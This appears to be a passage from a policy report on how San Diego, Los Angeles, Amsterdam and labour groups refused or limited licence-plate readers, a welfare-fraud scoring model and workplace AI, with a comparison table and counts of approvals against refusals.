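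By October 2026, residents feared that the federal government would use the readers' data in its immigration crackdown, and other cities were canceling their own contracts. On October 13, Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers, came out against them over immigration enforcement. McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* that his switch gave opponents five of the nine seats. But Mayor Todd Gloria, who supported the readers, could veto a council decision against them, and overriding him would take six votes.

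A news story on November 12 led to the sixth vote. *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026) revealed that the police had used the system in an internal affairs case. An officer had answered a domestic violence call in February 2025 and then begun a sexual relationship with the woman involved. According to La Prensa San Diego's *Campillo Withdraws Support for SDPD Flock Cameras* (2026), investigators had the plates of both their cars searched to see whether the two had been near each other. Some coverage had wrongly suggested that the officer used the cameras to track her. The investigators' search found nothing, but location data from his patrol car later placed it at her home.

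The department said its policy allowed such searches and that internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct cases. If the department was right about its policy, the use that ended the program was authorized. None of the board's four conditions, including a signed statement from Flock, would have prevented it, because they dealt mainly with the vendor and with police reporting on the system.

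Campillo withdrew his support that day, and Councilmember Marni von Wilpert, another supporter, called for a pause. The next day Gloria said he would not veto a decision to end the program. The council president moved the annual review forward from December, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The council voted four days after the story.

The council therefore had a majority against the readers a month before the scandal. Without the story, it would probably still have voted in December to end their use, but the mayor might well have stopped it. Campaigners and fear of federal agents seem to account for the first five votes, and press coverage for the sixth and for the speed of the decision. The reporters relied on internal affairs records that the city had published. Campillo's ambition may also have played a part, since La Prensa describes him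 as a front-runner for mayor in 2028.

San Diego's privacy board seems to have had little direct influence. Its members advised the council to refuse or stop the license plate readers three times, and each time the council's next vote kept them. Oakland's council likewise approved more cameras over its commission's objection in December 2025 (Gokhale, 2025, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*). San Diego's board did give opponents an official body that agreed with them. The ordinance mattered more because it put the readers on the council's agenda every year, so opponents who lost in 2025 knew when they could try again.

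### After the vote

By noon on the day after the vote, every officer except two administrators had lost access to the system. The city kept the records it had already saved as evidence and arranged for the rest to be deleted, which it would otherwise have kept for only 30 days. Ubicquia, which supplied the camera hardware, agreed to remove it at no charge. The city expects the cameras to be gone by February 1 (Ludy, 2026, *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*).

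San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a network of mounted plate readers. Its refusal should be harder to reverse than the one in 2020, when the city had no ordinance. The council ended the contract and also withdrew its authorization for the technology, so police who wanted another company's plate readers would have to write new reports, go before the board and win a council vote. A future council could still approve them, as the council did in 2023.

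The decision also applies only within San Diego. The county sheriff and the nearby city of Chula Vista keep license plate data for a year, and Escondido keeps it for two, according to KPBS. San Diego residents who commute to any of these places still have their plates recorded.

### Los Angeles and the change of vendor

In Los Angeles, the October motion to send the Axon pilot back to the police board got nine votes and needed ten (Rainey). In San Diego, five of the nine council members could end use of the readers, but overriding a veto took six. Opponents in both cities therefore needed two thirds of the council if the executive opposed them. San Diego's executive was an elected mayor, who had to decide in public days after a scandal and gave way. In Los Angeles it was an appointed board that had already made its decision, and opponents could not wait for an annual review and try again.

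The two councils also had different evidence. San Diego's members had evidence from almost three years of local use, including an access error and a set of internal searches. Los Angeles's members had mostly the police's claims about a system the department had not yet tried.

Whether Los Angeles's switch from Flock to Axon counts as a refusal depends on what residents objected to. People who distrust Flock's national search network, or how the company has handled federal access, may be satisfied with a vendor that offers better terms. People who object to the police recording where everyone drives have gained very little, since Axon's cameras do that too.

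A city that changes vendors also has to learn about the new one from scratch. Auditors have to learn a new log format, and settings that failed with the first vendor may fail differently with the second. A council that wants to end a use should therefore withdraw permission for the technology, as San Diego did. One that only wants different terms would do better to list them before looking for a new vendor.

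### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to check more closely for errors or fraud, then stopped it after measuring how well it worked. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw and published the results in June 2025. Unusually, the city had shared its records with the reporters.

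Dutch officials had reason to be careful because the national tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk model that included nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amsterdam wanted a model that would be fairer than its caseworkers, who until then had decided which applicants to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, call applicants in for questioning or visit their homes.

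The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of past addresses. They left out nationality, sex, age and postal code, and chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score.

The first tests still showed a bias against applicants who were not Dutch or had a non-Western background. Leaving out nationality does not help much if other characteristics, like a history of many addresses, are more common among migrants. The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

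Suppose the city has 1,000 past investigations. Of 400 applicants with a migration background, 240 had errors in their applications (60 percent), and so did 240 of the other 600 (40 percent). The overall rate is 48 percent. If both groups had that rate, there would be 192 cases with errors in the first group and 288 in the second. To get these numbers, the developers can count each case with an error as 0.8 of a case in the first group and 1.2 in the second, and adjust the cases without errors in the same way. The model is then trained on data with no link between migration background and errors, so it is less likely to treat a long list of addresses as suspicious. These figures are invented, but the city's method followed the same logic, and it removed most of the bias in tests on past data.

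The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, was not persuaded and opposed the project. Its members doubted that the city should score every applicant for possible wrongdoing at all, given the harm a false suspicion does to someone who needs the money. The city still went ahead with a pilot.

From April to July 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding real errors. In November 2023 the city announced that it would drop the project, on which it had spent roughly €500,000.

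The change probably occurred because the training data covered only people already selected for investigation, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. A correction made for the first group may therefore have introduced an imbalance in the second. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 people in the pilot, with men and women equally likely to be among them, a split of 45 women to 35 men would not be unusual. The model's failure to outperform the caseworkers was a stronger reason to stop.

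The recipients' council got the result it wanted, but apparently not for the reasons it gave. Had the pilot gone well, the city would probably have put Smart Check into regular use despite the objections. As in Allegheny County, officials acted on the complaint about bias, which they could measure, and not on the argument that they should not score applicants at all. Still, the city tested the tool on live cases for a limited time, compared it with the existing process, and stopped when the results were bad, which few others have done.

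Caseworkers went back to deciding whom to investigate. They may also be biased, and their judgment is harder to test because nobody can have them assess last year's applications afresh and compare the answers.

### Unions and cooperatives

Cooperatives whose members have voted down an AI tool are hard to find, and READ-COOP's members apparently never have. This is weak evidence about whether members would use that power, because few cooperatives run AI and a refusal may just be a manager deciding not to buy a tool.

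Unions have done more, usually by changing the rules for a tool. After the internal affairs searches of San Diego's plate readers came to light, the police union demanded that the city stop using Flock in non-criminal investigations of staff, and later told its members that the city had agreed, according to The Dispute Index. Police officers use the system and, in these cases, were also its targets. They had a union, a contract and direct access to their employer, and apparently got a limit on their own surveillance without a council vote.

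The Writers Guild of America went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract members then ratified, American film and television companies can't require a writer to use AI and must disclose when material they give a writer was AI-generated. The contract does not ban AI, and writers may use it if the company agrees. This is probably the clearest case of members voting on how an employer may use AI, but the vote covered a whole contract, including pay, and came only after a strike that few groups of workers could sustain.

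German works councils, which employees elect, have a stronger formal power. An employer needs their agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. But in January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT. The staff used their own accounts through a web browser, so the employer could not see what they did, and the court found no monitoring.

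Italian unions sued the delivery company Deliveroo over software that ranked riders for access to shifts. At the end of 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the software discriminated, because it treated riders who missed a shift through illness or a strike the same as those who simply didn't turn up. Deliveroo had already stopped using the software, so the ruling mattered mostly as a warning to other companies.

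### The cases compared

| | Who could refuse | What they knew | What triggered the decision | What replaced the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 2020 | The city, with no ordinance in force | Police were using cameras meant for traffic | Public protest | 500 new cameras with plate readers, from late 2023 |
| San Diego, 2026 | Five of nine council members, or six against a veto | Annual reports, the board's memos and published police files | Fear of immigration enforcement, then a news story | No plate readers; other police methods |
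| Los Angeles, 2026 | Ten of fifteen council members | Answers from the police, with no outside audit | The motion fell one vote short | Axon's cameras after Flock's |
| Amsterdam, 2023 | City government; the recipients' council only advised | Bias tests and a live pilot | The model did no better than caseworkers | Caseworkers' judgment |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Union members, by striking and voting on the contract | The general abilities of AI, not one system | The old contract expired | The same tools under new rules |

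Public protest or press reports led to both of San Diego's shutdowns, while Amsterdam acted on a test it had planned in advance. Such a pilot suits a welfare model because investigators can find out whether an application contains errors. A city could also test plate readers by comparing solved cases on streets with and without cameras, but this would show only whether the cameras help the police. San Diego's council members mostly accepted that they did, and seven of them still voted to end the program.

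### How many approvals for each refusal

Refusals get more news coverage than most approvals. In December 2025 San Diego's council approved all 54 police technologies it reviewed, 52 of them unanimously, including bomb-squad-style robots for the SWAT team and vehicle trackers. Nearly all the debate was about the other two. On April 9, 2026, the city's privacy board unanimously approved an armored tracked vehicle (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026). Three weeks later it rejected the plate readers and accepted the other 53 technologies, on the understanding that the police would carry out its recommendations (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Special Meeting*, 2026). In November the council ended the use of two technologies and renewed dozens.

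If the list had not changed since the previous December, the count is 52 renewals and two refusals. Including the 2023 and 2025 votes, San Diego's council has voted yes about 110 times under the ordinance and no twice. This counts many technologies more than once, but a department deciding whether to propose a new tool would reasonably expect the council to approve it.

There seems to be no national count of decisions under surveillance ordinances, and the nearest figure covers only one company, Flock. According to KPBS, 20 places voted to disable, reject or terminate Flock's technology in 2025. Flock said it signed 800 contracts that year, or 40 for every refusal. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because some contracts may be renewals or with private customers, and some police departments sign without a council vote.

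Most police equipment is probably uncontroversial, and a department may fix or drop a weak proposal before anyone votes on it, so a low refusal rate does not prove that review is a formality. A council may also refuse many proposals without understanding them. Cities could learn more by recording how many proposals departments withdrew, how many the council approved with conditions, and whether the department had met those conditions a year later. San Diego already has the annual reports it would need for this, but it would also have to count tools like Flock Nova, which the city exempted before anyone outside the administration knew they existed.
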